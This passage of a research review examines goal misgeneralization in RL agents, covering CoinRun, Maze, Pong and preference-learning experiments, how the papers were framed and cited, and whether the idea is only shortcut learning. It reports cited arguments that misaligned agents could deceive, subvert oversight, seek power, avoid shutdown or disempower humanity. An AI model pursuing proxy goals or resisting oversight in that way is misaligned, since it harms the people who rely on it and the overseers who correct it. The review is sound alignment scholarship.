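| July 2021 | Workshop poster | Objective robustness failure | A robustness failure with "different risks" from the usual ones |
| July 2022 | ICML paper | Goal misgeneralization | A robustness failure, unlike the capability failures studied before |
| January 2023 | Current preprint | Goal misgeneralization | A generalization failure, unlike the capability failures studied before |

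In the abstract of 28 May 2021, Langosco di Langosco, Sharkey and their co-authors argued directly that the problem was important. In the workshop abstract, Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey instead wrote that the problem was concerning because the failing agents remain competent. Langosco and colleagues did not mention risk in the ICML abstract.

Langosco and colleagues kept the safety argument in the introduction of the proceedings version, though someone who read only the abstracts might think they had dropped it to suit a machine learning conference. They call the problem especially concerning for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, and warn that highly advanced systems with the wrong goal could disempower humanity. The current preprint has the same paragraph.

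The 2021 preprint also included a broader impact statement, in which Langosco and colleagues wrote that highly capable agents with misaligned objectives "could be catastrophic when deployed in the real world". They hoped that demonstrations in simple environments would make this risk more tangible. They also considered that the research might do harm if an adversary learned to change an agent's surroundings so that the agent pursued the wrong objective. The main text of the ICML paper has no such statement, but the warning in its introduction is at least as strong.

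Langosco and colleagues made their latest changes after the conference, in a version posted on 9 January 2023. It replaces "robustness" with "generalization" in the abstract and much of the text. It also makes a more modest claim for the experiments, which is fitting because they were designed to produce goal misgeneralization. In the proceedings, the authors listed among their contributions a demonstration that goal misgeneralization "can be a significant issue", even when capability failures are rare. In the current version, they "experimentally showcase" it.

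This version also lists Laurent Orseau of DeepMind as an author. He had run the gridworld check of the definition but joined after ICML's deadline for adding authors, so he was only thanked in the proceedings, where his contributions were described as "worthy of authorship".

### Why "objective robustness" became "goal misgeneralization"

Shah suggested the name "goal misgeneralization", which appeared in the ICML paper in July 2022, about three months before his own paper came out. Langosco and colleagues credit him in a note in the current preprint and say they previously used "objective robustness failure", but they don't explain there why they preferred the new term.

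"Goal misgeneralization" was plausibly a clearer term for machine learning researchers than "objective robustness". "Objective robustness" is hard to understand without knowing the alignment literature, since "objective" might mean the training objective, the agent's own objective or the opposite of "subjective". Alignment researchers also disagreed over how the term related to inner alignment, a dispute that robustness researchers had no need to settle. "Goal misgeneralization" describes what went wrong and pairs naturally with a failure of capabilities to generalize.

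The new name was also ambiguous to RL researchers, who often use "goal" to mean a particular state that an agent must reach, such as a square in a maze. Langosco and colleagues therefore clarified that they meant goal-directed behaviour in general.

### How the conference paper addressed its audience

ICML's page for the paper by Langosco and colleagues lists its subject keywords, which include robustness in deep learning, deep RL, inverse RL, and "Fairness, Equity, Justice and Safety". Three others are "Everything Else" categories, under deep learning, RL and the social aspects of machine learning. None is specifically about alignment, and safety is grouped with fairness. The keywords are consistent with a paper meant for both robustness and safety researchers, but they are weak evidence of how Langosco and colleagues saw their work, because authors choose keywords from a fixed list.

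Inverse RL, a less obvious choice, is the problem of inferring from an agent's behaviour which reward it is trying to obtain. Researchers in that area had long known that the same behaviour can fit many rewards. Langosco and colleagues take up a distinction that Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh drew in 2016. Some rewards are impossible to tell apart because they always favour the same behaviour, as when one is double the other. Others would favour different behaviour, but only in situations the observer has never seen.

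In CoinRun, the situation missing from training is a level where the coin is away from the right-hand wall. The 2021 preprint by Langosco and colleagues treats the agent as the observer, with a history of actions and rewards that fits many reward functions. Those functions would recommend different actions in other situations. This gave machine learning readers a familiar, technical way to approach the problem that did not depend on any view about advanced AI.

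The paper also gave robustness researchers a problem to work on. Some of them, including Krueger, had developed ways to train a model across several environments so that it relies on relationships that hold in all of them. Langosco and colleagues suggest that such methods might help an agent learn the true cause of its reward. They describe existing work on robustness as "largely complementary" to their own.

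Langosco and colleagues insisted that goal misgeneralization deserved its own name. They compared it to adversarial robustness, the study of inputs that someone has altered to make a network fail, which most machine learning researchers already accepted as a distinct topic. They argued that goal misgeneralization likewise has distinct causes and poses distinct problems. The comparison shows that they wanted it to have similar standing, but their four demonstrations could not establish that by themselves.

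The slides for the ICML talk present a simpler case. Langosco and colleagues introduce "two ways to fail out-of-distribution", show an example of each in CoinRun, and stress that the second policy is capable and goal-directed, "yet it still fails". The last line describes the threat as a "non-random failure, targeted at achieving a goal". The slides don't mention AGI, deception or human disempowerment, so someone who saw only the slides could learn the distinction between capabilities and goals without learning why the authors thought it might matter so much. A short talk has to leave things out, so the omission doesn't show that the authors were hiding their motives.

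### DeepMind's paper stayed a preprint

Shah and his co-authors start their abstract with AI alignment and its concern with "AI systems that pursue unintended goals", rather than with out-of-distribution robustness, as the ICML abstract does. They next introduce specification gaming as the better-known cause of such goals, and then describe goal misgeneralization as a kind of robustness failure.

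DeepMind promoted the paper with a blog post on 7 October 2022. Shah and colleagues warned in the post that if training produced a deceptive system, it would try to subvert human oversight to carry out its plans. The post was written for a general audience and emphasized catastrophic risk, which the ICML abstract and slides may have played down.

The paper by Shah and colleagues seems never to have appeared at a peer-reviewed venue. dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists it only as a preprint. Many influential machine learning papers are preprints, and the lack of review doesn't make the experiments wrong. But it limits the peer-reviewed evidence of goal misgeneralization. The ICML paper covers agents in simple games and grids, while no conference or journal appears to have reviewed the language-model example, the definition that works outside RL or the extended argument about catastrophe,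 which all come from the preprint.

### What is known of the reviews

The formal reviews of the first paper do not appear to be public. The workshop had reviewers, since its *Author Instructions* told authors to address any relevant feedback in their final four-page papers, but the reviewers' comments on this paper are not available. ICML did not publish its reviews in 2022. Readers therefore cannot tell whether reviewers asked for the calmer abstract or what they thought of the word "goal". The paragraph on disempowerment is in the published paper, so if any reviewer objected to it, the objection did not get it removed.

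The most detailed public criticism came from readers of the June 2021 forum announcement. To find out what the CoinRun network had learned, the team had partly relied on tools from an earlier study of the game. A reader who knew those tools well pointed out that CoinRun exists in two slightly different versions. The network in the earlier study had learned on the original version, while the team's altered levels came from the Procgen version. Some of the change the team saw inside the network might therefore have come from the different images rather than the displaced coin. The reader had no doubt, however, that the agent's behaviour was best described as trying to reach the end of the level.

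The ICML paper gives more weight to two simpler and more direct tests, which use the critic's estimates and the permeable wall. The comment may or may not have prompted these tests.

Another reader noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the share of training levels with a random coin rose. He suggested that a few random coins might teach an agent that running right was not enough, but not teach it the skill to do better. If so, varying the coin's position would partly replace goal failures with capability failures. The main text of the ICML paper doesn't discuss this possibility. Both readers engaged closely with the distinction between goals and capabilities, but they were on a forum for alignment researchers, so their comments are little evidence of how the intended audience reacted.

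Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) brought a fuller version of the safety argument to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, they argued that ordinary training methods could give future AGI systems misaligned goals. In the ICLR abstract, they call the work a position paper, meaning that it argues for a view rather than reporting a new result, and describe the AGI systems as "hypothetical". In another, blunter version of the abstract, they use neither term and argue that AGIs could come to pursue goals that conflict with human interests unless people make a substantial effort to prevent it.

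The difference in wording does not show that sceptical reviewers, or anyone else, asked for it. ICLR could also have accepted the paper even if its reviewers did not believe the conclusion or think that the CoinRun results supported it. ICLR normally publishes its reviews, and the reviewers' comments would be much better evidence of what persuaded them than the decision to accept.

Dorn and colleagues presented a follow-up study, *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, at a 2023 workshop of NeurIPS, another major machine learning conference. They observed that few works had yet focused on the "relatively new" problem of goal misgeneralization. Here too, acceptance shows that the workshop was open to the topic, but not what its reviewers thought of the idea.

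## Who cites the papers, and for what purpose?

Papers cite Langosco and colleagues, or Shah and colleagues, for different reasons, so counting citations is less informative than looking at how each paper uses the idea. Some authors present goal misgeneralization as a risk to explain. Others treat it as an instance of spurious correlation, a task to train on, or a problem to solve, and some mention it only in passing.

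Seven papers from 2023 to 2026 illustrate this range. They came from a preprint server search for work on RL generalization and goal misgeneralization, a web search, and a few individual leads, so they can't show how common each use is. The search favoured papers that use the term "goal misgeneralization". It would easily miss a paper that cited the CoinRun result as one more spurious correlation without using the term, and we would expect such citations if absorption had occurred. The sample therefore probably makes engagement look more common than it was.

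### A problem to solve and a task to train on

Two of the papers propose remedies, and both keep the distinction between capabilities and goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which compares two training objectives, begins by defining "safe generalization" as requiring a policy to act capably in new situations and to use its capabilities to pursue the intended goal. The abstract describes goal misgeneralization as a risk but doesn't mention advanced AI or catastrophe, so a robustness researcher could accept all of it without having a view on either.

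*Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) takes its definition from Langosco and colleagues but leaves out their calculation comparing agents with devices. It also changes one of their conditions for the failure. Langosco and colleagues required both varied training and a misleading proxy, whereas the 2024 paper requires that "either the training environment is not diverse enough" or such a proxy exists, so it treats varied training as a remedy rather than part of the cause.

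The two statements are compatible if they refer to different kinds of variety. In CoinRun, the obstacles varied while the coin's position stayed fixed. But the changed wording makes goal misgeneralization sound like an ordinary shortage of training data, and it omits the more worrying half of the original claim, that better training can make an agent more competent at pursuing the wrong goal.

A third paper, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), treats the altered game mainly as a test to pass. It calls goal misgeneralization "a particular form of OOD failure" in RL. Its review of related work covers the usual concerns of robustness research, such as self-driving cars and healthcare, and notes that many methods for OOD generalization have hardly improved on a simple baseline for images. The paper proposes a method called ACE, meant to help an agent carry a concept from one environment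 to another. It applies ACE to CoinRun and presents the method as a strong candidate for OOD benchmarks in general.

This is close to what absorption would look like, but the word "solving" in the title raises the question of whether the method would help when nobody has identified the proxy. An agent that collects displaced coins has overcome one proxy, in a game where everyone already knew which proxy to look for. The same question applies to the other two papers.

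### A spurious correlation and a puzzle about goals

*Bad Habits* (2023) belongs to the literature on spurious correlations and shortcuts. It studies agents whose behaviour helps to create such correlations, and describes this as a special case of the OOD generalization that Kirk and colleagues surveyed. The setup is much like CoinRun's, but the paper explains the failure by what the agent has come to rely on rather than what it is trying to achieve.

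Reading the CoinRun result as a case of spurious correlation is reasonable. Shah and colleagues make the reverse connection in an appendix, where they interpret spurious correlations in image classifiers as goal misgeneralization. If the connection works in both directions, researchers can use either vocabulary, and their choice depends more on their field than on the experiment.

The follow-up study by Dorn and colleagues described its agents in terms of goals. The agents generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, and it was often hard to explain which one an agent would choose. The researchers therefore looked for subtle features of an environment that might lead an agent to pursue one goal over another. The study treats goal misgeneralization as a phenomenon that needs an explanation, which a score would not provide.

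Dorn and colleagues presented *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* at a workshop on goal-conditioned RL, a branch of mainstream research in which the designer tells the agent which goal to pursue. The title extends that idea to cues that nobody intended as instructions. Although it is a single workshop paper, it comes closest of the seven to the engagement that the original researchers had hoped for, because it brings a question about unintended goals to RL researchers in terms they already use.

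### Evidence in arguments about risk

Alignment papers can rely much more heavily on the experiments. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes governing groups of AI agents through monitoring, rewards and sanctions. It has an early section on goal misgeneralization, between sections on mesa-optimization and on why capable systems might seek power. That section describes the CoinRun, Maze, and Keys and Chests experiments, along with three of the demonstrations by Shah and colleagues.

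Pierucci and colleagues cite the experiments to support the first step of a longer argument, that models can acquire internal goals that differ from what their developers specified. They then argue that many different goals would give a system reasons to protect itself and gather resources, that such a system might treat safety training as an obstacle, and that developers therefore need outside institutions to keep agents in check. They call the goal misgeneralization studies the most direct empirical evidence that goals can emerge spontaneously. That goes beyond what the studies found, since both describe behaviour without showing that an agent represents a goal internally.

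Pierucci and colleagues also write that the studies formalize the failure by comparing agents with devices. Only Langosco and colleagues did this, so treating the two papers as one makes the language-model example seem to have a mathematical basis that it lacks.

The same paper is more cautious about the later steps. It cites a systematic review that found strong evidence of specification gaming and growing evidence of goal misgeneralization, but no clear example of full, intentional power-seeking in current systems. It suggests this is probably because the systems are not yet sophisticated enough, not because the theory is wrong. A sceptic could fairly reply that the absence of examples fits both explanations.

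In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that a capable agent that regards its goal as settled has a reason to weaken people's power to override it. Clark briefly mentions goal misgeneralization in a list with power-seeking, reward tampering and overoptimization, citing the literature on them as evidence that such tendencies are measurable and not merely hypothetical. The list obscures a difference in the evidence, since researchers had watched agents pursue proxy goals in games, while much of the case for power-seeking consists of theorems.

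One of those theoretical results does build on the ambiguity that CoinRun illustrates. As Clark describes it, Krakovna and Kramar's 2023 paper considers all the goals compatible with an agent's training, and they argue that an agent which learns one of them is likely to avoid being shut down in a new situation. Krakovna also co-wrote the DeepMind paper on goal misgeneralization. Clark notes that the result is analytic, not experimental, and assumes that the agent acquires some goal. The CoinRun experiment makes it easier to believe that several goals can be compatible with the same training, but it provides no evidence about shutdown.

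Some of the papers on generalization describe the experiment but omit the argument about risk. Pierucci and colleagues include that argument and state the experimental result more strongly than the original paper did.

### The main survey of RL generalization

A field survey is a stronger test of the research's reception than any of these papers, because its writers must choose which ideas from a whole area to include. Kirk and colleagues wrote the main survey of zero-shot generalization in deep RL. The January 2023 version cites neither Langosco and colleagues nor Shah and colleagues, although Kirk had commented on a draft of the Langosco paper.

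Timing partly explains this. The survey first appeared in 2021, and most of its references are from that year or earlier. The ICML paper came out in July 2022 and the DeepMind paper that October, so a nearly finished revision might well have missed both. But the first preprint on the CoinRun result dates from May 2021, and the survey cites many preprints from later that year, including a November one about Procgen. It also cites a few works from 2022, and its authors thank several people for pointing out missing references.

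The survey covers only single agents that don't continue to learn after deployment. This excludes some of the demonstrations, such as the agent that followed a bad partner and the tree-chopping agent, which kept learning. The CoinRun experiment with altered levels fits, because it tests one trained agent, without further learning, on levels unlike those it trained on.

Another possible reason is that Kirk and colleagues organised the survey around benchmarks and methods, and the Langosco paper introduced no named benchmark or method. But the survey does include comparable work. Its list of 55 environments includes Toybox, a set of adjustable Atari games whose designers used them to examine agents trained on a single variant, much like moving the coin in CoinRun to find out what an agent has learned. The survey also has a short passage on research into why RL agents fail to generalize, where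 the CoinRun result would have fitted easily.

The omission is odder because the survey recommends that researchers control specific factors and let a generator vary the rest. The altered CoinRun levels do this by controlling the coin's position. They also meet the survey's requirement that a single policy be able to solve every level, since fetching the coin works on all of them.

### What the survey's framework would make of CoinRun

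The survey's concepts can describe the coin experiment quite precisely. Kirk and colleagues discuss training sets in which two factors are linked, such as one where either friction or gravity varies but never both together. Generalizing to new combinations is then harder than if both had varied together. In standard CoinRun the link is tighter, because the coin's place relative to the end of the level never changes. Testing the agent with the coin elsewhere therefore requires it to extrapolate from a single value.

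Kirk and colleagues see "no reason to expect a policy to generalise correctly to entirely unseen values" if it was trained with standard RL methods and the test requires extrapolation. They add that even a little extra variety can help, which is consistent with what Langosco and colleagues saw when they moved the coin in 2% of training levels. A generalization researcher could therefore regard the CoinRun result as a well-chosen example of something the field already expected.

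The framework includes much less about what the agent does when it fails. Kirk and colleagues do object to the habit of reporting generalization as a single number. They propose testing agents on several sets of levels, each with a different kind of shift, and plotting the scores together. Such a chart would show that an agent does badly when the coin moves, but every score on it would still measure reward, so it would not separate the kinds of failure that Langosco and colleagues distinguished.

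The same limitation affects the many methods in the survey that improved scores on CoinRun or on Procgen as a whole. Several alter the images during training, for instance by changing colours or mixing visual styles, so that the agent relies less on incidental details. Higher scores on standard CoinRun levels do not show whether the agent has learned to fetch the coin or merely to run to the right.

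Other methods try to learn which features matter by comparing different training environments. Langosco and colleagues had hoped that such methods might help, but according to the survey, they can work only if the factors that change in the test also vary in training. These methods therefore have nothing to compare if the coin never moves during training.

Safety comes up in the survey's passage on whether a policy should continue to learn after deployment. Kirk and colleagues note that checking a model before a high-stakes use will be expensive, and that a fixed policy needs checking only once. They don't go on to ask what goal the checked policy has acquired.

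The survey does not cite the CoinRun paper at all, even as another case of poor generalization, which would count as absorption. The omission therefore doesn't fit neatly under either engagement or absorption. It suggests that, as late as January 2023, even a researcher who knew the work did not consider it essential to a survey of the field. This evidence is modest because the survey was largely complete before the paper had its final name or a conference acceptance.

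*Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey of a neighbouring field, came closer to the subject. It reviews methods that use cause and effect to improve RL. Its section on spurious correlations ends by arguing that policies that generalize well across contexts tend to be less sensitive to these correlations, and vice versa. The passage doesn't mention goal misgeneralization, although the survey appeared a year after the ICML paper.

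The CoinRun agent would have been a useful test of that claim, which holds only if the misleading feature changes in some of the contexts. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* allows for this because it proposes creating new training domains by intervening on hidden variables, and moving the coin would be one such intervention. The survey also notes that work on generalization usually aims to assess how well a policy performs, while work on spurious correlation aims to identify which causes matter. Identifying causes is closer to asking what an agent is pursuing, so the CoinRun result may fit better in causal RL than in the benchmark literature it came from.

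### Studies of whole literatures

No study appears to have measured how often AI safety researchers and mainstream machine learning researchers cite each other. The nearest equivalent, Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), covers the divide between AI safety and AI ethics, which deals with harms such as bias and unfair treatment. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords followed by a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. They classified 2,874 of these as purely about safety, just under 3% of the papers they started with.

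The researchers also found that, among authors with at least two papers in the selection, 83.1% of co-author links joined people in the same category. About 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two fields, and separation increased when the researchers removed the best-connected authors from the network. Cooperation between the fields therefore depended on a few people. Similarly, in the history of the CoinRun paper, a few individuals, such as Krueger and Kirk, connected alignment with generalization research. However, the divide is less absolute than the 83.1% suggests, since the same keyword method classed 51% of those authors as having worked on both subjects.

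Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship over citations because they regard citations as noisy and an imperfect sign of how readers received an idea. The same objection applies to judging the reception of goal misgeneralization by its citation count. Their own data couldn't show how the field received it either. They describe safety research as including robustness and distributional shift as well as existential risk, so a paper on noisy images and a paper on deceptive AI could both count as safety. Measuring the reception of goal misgeneralization requires separating those two kinds of work. Roytburg and Miller also excluded preprints, including the DeepMind paper.

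*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) maps peer-reviewed safety research by recording which terms appear together in titles and abstracts, and it finds four clusters. The largest concerns trust, accountability and the assurance that systems are safe. Another covers safe RL, mostly the control of agents under constraints in uncertain environments. A third covers supervised learning, including methods for handling outliers and learning robust representations. The paper concludes that AI safety is a natural extension of the way engineers have long made physical systems reliable.

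If most peer-reviewed safety research looks like that, a paper about an agent that fails under distribution shift could be accepted as safety research without anyone engaging with its argument about misaligned goals. The method covers only titles and abstracts, which is a limitation here because the ICML abstract omits the warning about human disempowerment. A map of this kind would therefore group the paper with work on robustness.

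## Is goal misgeneralization anything more than shortcut learning?

The deflationary view is that the CoinRun agent took a shortcut, as image classifiers do, and that the word "goal" adds nothing to the explanation. Langosco and colleagues partly agree. They write that goal misgeneralization can resemble what happens when a classifier uses unreliable features, and they call both "a form of competent misgeneralization". But they still argue that goal misgeneralization deserves its own category.

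### Researchers who call it a shortcut

The plainest version of the deflationary reading comes from Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*. They write that shortcut learning in deep RL "is referred to as goal misgeneralization", and they explain the term as solving a sub-goal that lines up with the true objective. Their software provides 50 variations on 16 Atari games. They trained agents on the original games, then tested them on altered ones, with these average scores:

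| Game | What changed | Before | After | Random play after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The enemy stands still after returning the ball | 16.0 | −12.6 | −20.1 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | The maze has a different layout | 2,312 | 456 | 135 |
| Freeway | All the cars have the same colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 0 |
| Kangaroo | There are no monkeys or falling coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |

These drops probably have different causes. The researchers think the Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorized a pattern instead of learning to navigate, which is closer to capability misgeneralization. In Kangaroo, punching monkeys earns more points than climbing up to rescue the baby kangaroo, so removing the monkeys may have removed the agent's main source of points. The original reward would then be partly responsible for the drop. *HackAtari* presents all of these results as misgeneralization, but an average score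 cannot distinguish between these causes.

The Pong example came from a related project. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues call the misalignment problem "an RL instantiation of the shortcut learning problem". In the same passage, they say that a misaligned agent is especially serious if it conflicts with recognized ethical values or has broad capabilities. They evidently think the failure can be a case of shortcut learning and still have serious consequences.

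*Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) also cites the CoinRun work as a case of shortcut learning. But Quentin Delfosse and Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt worked on all three papers, so the papers reflect one group's position more than three independent judgments.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* describes goal misgeneralization as similar to shortcut learning but with an emphasis on "shortcut *reward functions*, rather than shortcut policies". A shortcut policy ties a cue to an action, such as "if the enemy's paddle is higher, move up". An agent with a shortcut reward function acts as if the wrong thing earned the reward, and it may find new ways to get that thing when its surroundings change. The paper cites *Bad Habits* as an example of work on shortcut policies.

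### Correlations that a policy creates for itself

*Bad Habits* describes the misleading features in the work of Langosco and colleagues as "intentionally introduced". It instead studies correlations that arise unintentionally because an agent's policy determines what the agent experiences.

The main example is the Frozen T-Maze. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal that indicates which of two goals at the far end is correct. The reward is +1 for the correct goal, −1 for the wrong one, and −0.1 for each step. The agent sees the signal only once but can remember earlier observations. At first, it needs to remember the signal all the way to the end. Once it has settled on one path for green and another for purple, it can forget the signal, because its location already indicates which goal is correct.

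The researchers then put ice in the middle of the maze, which made agents slip from one path to the other. Agents that had learned to ignore the signal could no longer choose the correct goal. Both paths had been open to them in the original maze, so the ice only forced them onto routes they had stopped taking.

The researchers call this policy confounding, and they define it by comparing what an agent observes with what would follow from an intervention. Let L₈ be the agent's location at step 8 and π* the best policy. For an agent that always follows π*, being at the green goal means that the signal was green:

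R^π*(L₈ = green goal) = +1

If something else puts the agent there, the signal could have been either colour:

R^π*(do(L₈ = green goal)) = ±1

The "do" marks an intervention, which sets the location regardless of how the agent would normally have reached it. A policy confounds the agent's simplified picture of its situation when the two calculations give different results for either the reward or what happens next.

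To check this explanation, the researchers swapped the remembered signal for the other colour and measured how much the agent's choice of moves changed. After 10,000 training steps, the signal strongly affected the agent's choice at the top right of the maze. Later in training, that effect disappeared and the signal's effect at the starting point grew.

The training method also mattered. PPO, which Langosco and colleagues used, learns only from what the current policy does. Its performance on the icy maze rose at first, then fell as the agent settled on particular paths. DQN, which learns from a store of past experience, continued to do well with a store of 100,000 experiences but got worse with only 10,000. Replacing 20% of the PPO agent's actions with random ones prevented the decline in this maze. Random actions were not enough in another environment, where the agent had to collect a key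 before opening a door.

The contrast with Langosco and colleagues is only partly fair. They fixed the position of the cheese in Maze, but the original CoinRun already had a proxy because it put the coin at the end of every level, so they added only the test. The tree-chopping agent that Shah and colleagues trained also resembles the agents in *Bad Habits*, since its own growing skill broke the link between faster chopping and more reward.

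*Bad Habits* also weakens the objection that these failures occur only when researchers plant a misleading feature. Its experiments use small grids, however, and do not show how common the problem is in realistic settings. Its argument does not depend on attributing a wrong goal to the agent. In one hypothetical example, a robot usually fetches coffee by a direct corridor and visits the printer room only to make copies. When the corridor is blocked, it goes through the printer room to get coffee and comes back with a copy of a paper. One could say that the robot pursued the wrong goal or that it lost track of which errand it was on, since its path would look the same either way.

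### What "misaligned" means in Pong

In Pong, the agent and an enemy each use a paddle to hit a ball back and forth, and the agent scores when the ball gets past the enemy's paddle. The game moves the enemy's paddle to follow the ball with a slight delay. Delfosse and colleagues had an agent play at random for 100,000 frames and found a 99.6% correlation between the vertical positions of the enemy's paddle and the ball. An agent can therefore place its own paddle by watching the enemy's paddle instead of the ball.

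The researchers discovered this with an agent they had designed to be easy to interpret. It computes quantities that people can understand, such as the distance between two objects, and then uses a decision tree to choose a move. In one position, the tree based its move on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The researchers suggest that the enemy paddle's position was more reliable information than the ball's because the ball flickers on the screen.

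The researchers then made the enemy invisible, though it kept playing. Both the readable agent and ordinary deep RL agents fell to the level of random play. Maps of which pixels mattered to the deep agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which made their behaviour look sensible. When the researchers retrained the readable agent without any information about the enemy, it could play with the enemy visible or invisible.

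Dillies and colleagues call policies "misaligned" when they fail to learn the intended task because they rely on shortcuts. Their main case is Pong, where they say the agents used the enemy's vertical position to estimate the ball's. If so, the agent may still be trying to return the ball and be wrong only about where it is. "Misaligned" here describes a policy that depends on the wrong evidence, and does not imply that the agent has acquired a goal that conflicts with its designers' intentions.

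The researchers propose a causal world model as a remedy, meaning a description of which quantities in a game determine which others. They built a tool that infers such a model from the game's memory, but it made a mistake similar to that of the Pong agents. It confused the ball's vertical speed with a paddle's, because the enemy paddle nearly always moves with the ball and a rule that matched the two was simpler than the true one. The researchers suggest that the tool could correct this by changing the ball's speed and checking whether the paddle's movement changed as a direct result. Nobody would say that this tool, which only fits equations, had a goal in Pong, so a mistake of this kind is poor evidence that the agents had acquired a wrong goal.

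### Three arguments for a separate category

Langosco and colleagues argue that a competent agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach "arbitrarily bad states", whereas an incompetent agent risks only accidents. CoinRun doesn't demonstrate this, because both kinds of failure score zero. Neither does Pong, where the agents did somewhat better than random play when the enemy stood still and about as badly when it was invisible. The best support is still the agent that followed a bad partner and did worse than random movement.

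The argument is sound in principle, since some harmful outcomes take skill to bring about. But it concerns the consequences of a failure, so someone who thinks goal misgeneralization is just shortcut learning could accept all of it. Relying on a misleading feature could cause both harmless and catastrophic failures.

Their second argument is that RL lets us distinguish goals from capabilities, which is difficult in supervised learning. Roughly, capabilities correspond to understanding how the environment works, and goals to understanding what earns reward. CoinRun supports this well. The agent survives by responding to the pits and enemies it sees, and moving the coin doesn't affect this, so an observer can count deaths separately from arrivals at the wrong place.

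In Pong, the agent's skill is hard to separate from the misleading cue. The skill consists of putting its paddle where the ball will arrive, and the agent uses the enemy's paddle as its cue for doing that, so hiding the enemy removes the skill too. The misleading cue in CoinRun instead affects where the agent goes. *HackAtari* presents both games as examples of misaligned agents, but only CoinRun is a clear case of competence directed at the wrong outcome.

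Ngo and colleagues offer a third argument, the most useful for sorting these cases. They consider an agent that plans with two learned models. A transition model, p(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), predicts the next state from the current state and action. A reward model, p(r_t | s_t), predicts how much reward a state will bring. A better transition model should make the agent more competent, but if the reward model is systematically biased, the agent will plan more competently toward the wrong goal. Measures that normally improve generalization could therefore be useless or harmful.

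This is a thought experiment, and neither the CoinRun agent nor the Pong agents planned this way. A planner that still valued scoring and predicted the ball's path accurately would return the ball whatever the enemy did. Better knowledge of the world would therefore fix the Pong failure, which is why Dillies and colleagues want a causal world model. Better knowledge of pits and enemies would only help the CoinRun agent reach the end of the level more reliably. Training on 100,000 varied levels had roughly that effect, producing robust skills without teaching the agent to fetch the coin. This supports the claim that ordinary fixes may be useless against a wrong goal. It doesn't show that they do harm, because the agent would have scored nothing in either case.

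### Shortcuts in what an agent values

Someone who thinks goal misgeneralization is just shortcut learning could reasonably reply to Ngo and colleagues that a reward model is also a neural network and can learn shortcuts like any other network.

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, studied this. In preference learning, people compare recordings of an agent's behaviour, a network learns a reward function from their choices, and a new agent then trains on the learned reward. If the true reward depends on a feature z₁ but not on z₂, and the two nearly always occur together in the recordings, the network may learn a reward that depends on z₂.

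In one task, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal square. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when the agent stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stays there, still water is a sign of success. A network could therefore learn to reward still water, which an agent can produce by stopping anywhere.

Chen and colleagues tested the standard method against one that chooses which recordings to compare and sorts them all into a single ranking, running each method five times on six tasks. On a version of the water task with a row of lava to cross, the standard method's average return was 8.70 (standard deviation 12.83), and the new method's was 17.65 (standard deviation 1.97). How often a run learned the misleading feature as its goal mattered most. The researchers describe the statistical evidence for their method as not particularly strong.

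They treat reward confusion as a type of causal confusion, in which a model depends on a spurious correlation. They note that earlier work had studied causal confusion as a cause of complete failure to learn goal-directed behaviour, but add that it can instead make an agent pursue an incorrect goal.

Their case doesn't strictly fit the definition of goal misgeneralization, because the second agent trains on an incorrect reward and may pursue it faithfully. But it shows that the same error can be both a shortcut and a wrong goal. Calling it a shortcut explains how it arose, while calling it a wrong goal identifies which part of the system contains it and what kind of behaviour to expect. A narrower version of Ngo and colleagues' argument still holds, namely that a shortcut in what an agent values needs a different remedy from a shortcut in how it understands the world.

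Zhao (2025), in the McGill University doctoral thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, calls the division between capability failures and goal failures "a sensible abstraction from a behavioral standpoint" but says that the work does not build on it. Zhao studied agents that imagine future states and then try to reach them. Some of those states are impossible. For example, an agent that has picked up a sword but no shield can't reach a state in which it holds only the shield. Zhao added a component that learns to reject such targets, and argues that it reduces both kinds of failure. Judging whether a target is reachable requires an understanding of the agent's own abilities, and rejecting bad targets makes the agent less likely to pursue them.

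This makes goal misgeneralization a kind of delusional planning, a description that fits CoinRun poorly. The end of the level is reachable, so a component that rejects only impossible targets would not reject it. Zhao also draws the distinction for agents that receive an explicit goal, whereas Langosco and colleagues studied agents that had to learn what to pursue from reward alone.

### What would separate the two readings

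The readings imply different behavior when an agent's usual action no longer leads to its usual outcome. For example, in a CoinRun level where the only route to the right-hand end begins with a long stretch to the left, an agent that has only learned to press right would get stuck, while one that pursues the end of the level would turn back and find the route. The experiment with the permeable wall does not settle which reading is correct, because pressing right was also the way through the wall.

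The Maze agent provides better evidence. Langosco and colleagues tested it on generated mazes, where the walls often force an agent to move away from the corner it is heading for. The agent still reached the corner, which it could not have done with a simple rule such as "go up and to the right", so describing the corner as its goal helps predict its moves. A correlation between the corner and the cheese still explains why it learned to go there.

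Researchers could run a similar check in Pong by recording whether the agent's paddle stays level with the enemy's or drifts about when the enemy stands still. If it stayed level, the agent would be competently following the wrong object, but the published scores aren't enough to tell whether it did. Staying level would still be weaker evidence of a goal than finding a new route through a maze, because following a paddle up and down takes only a simple rule.

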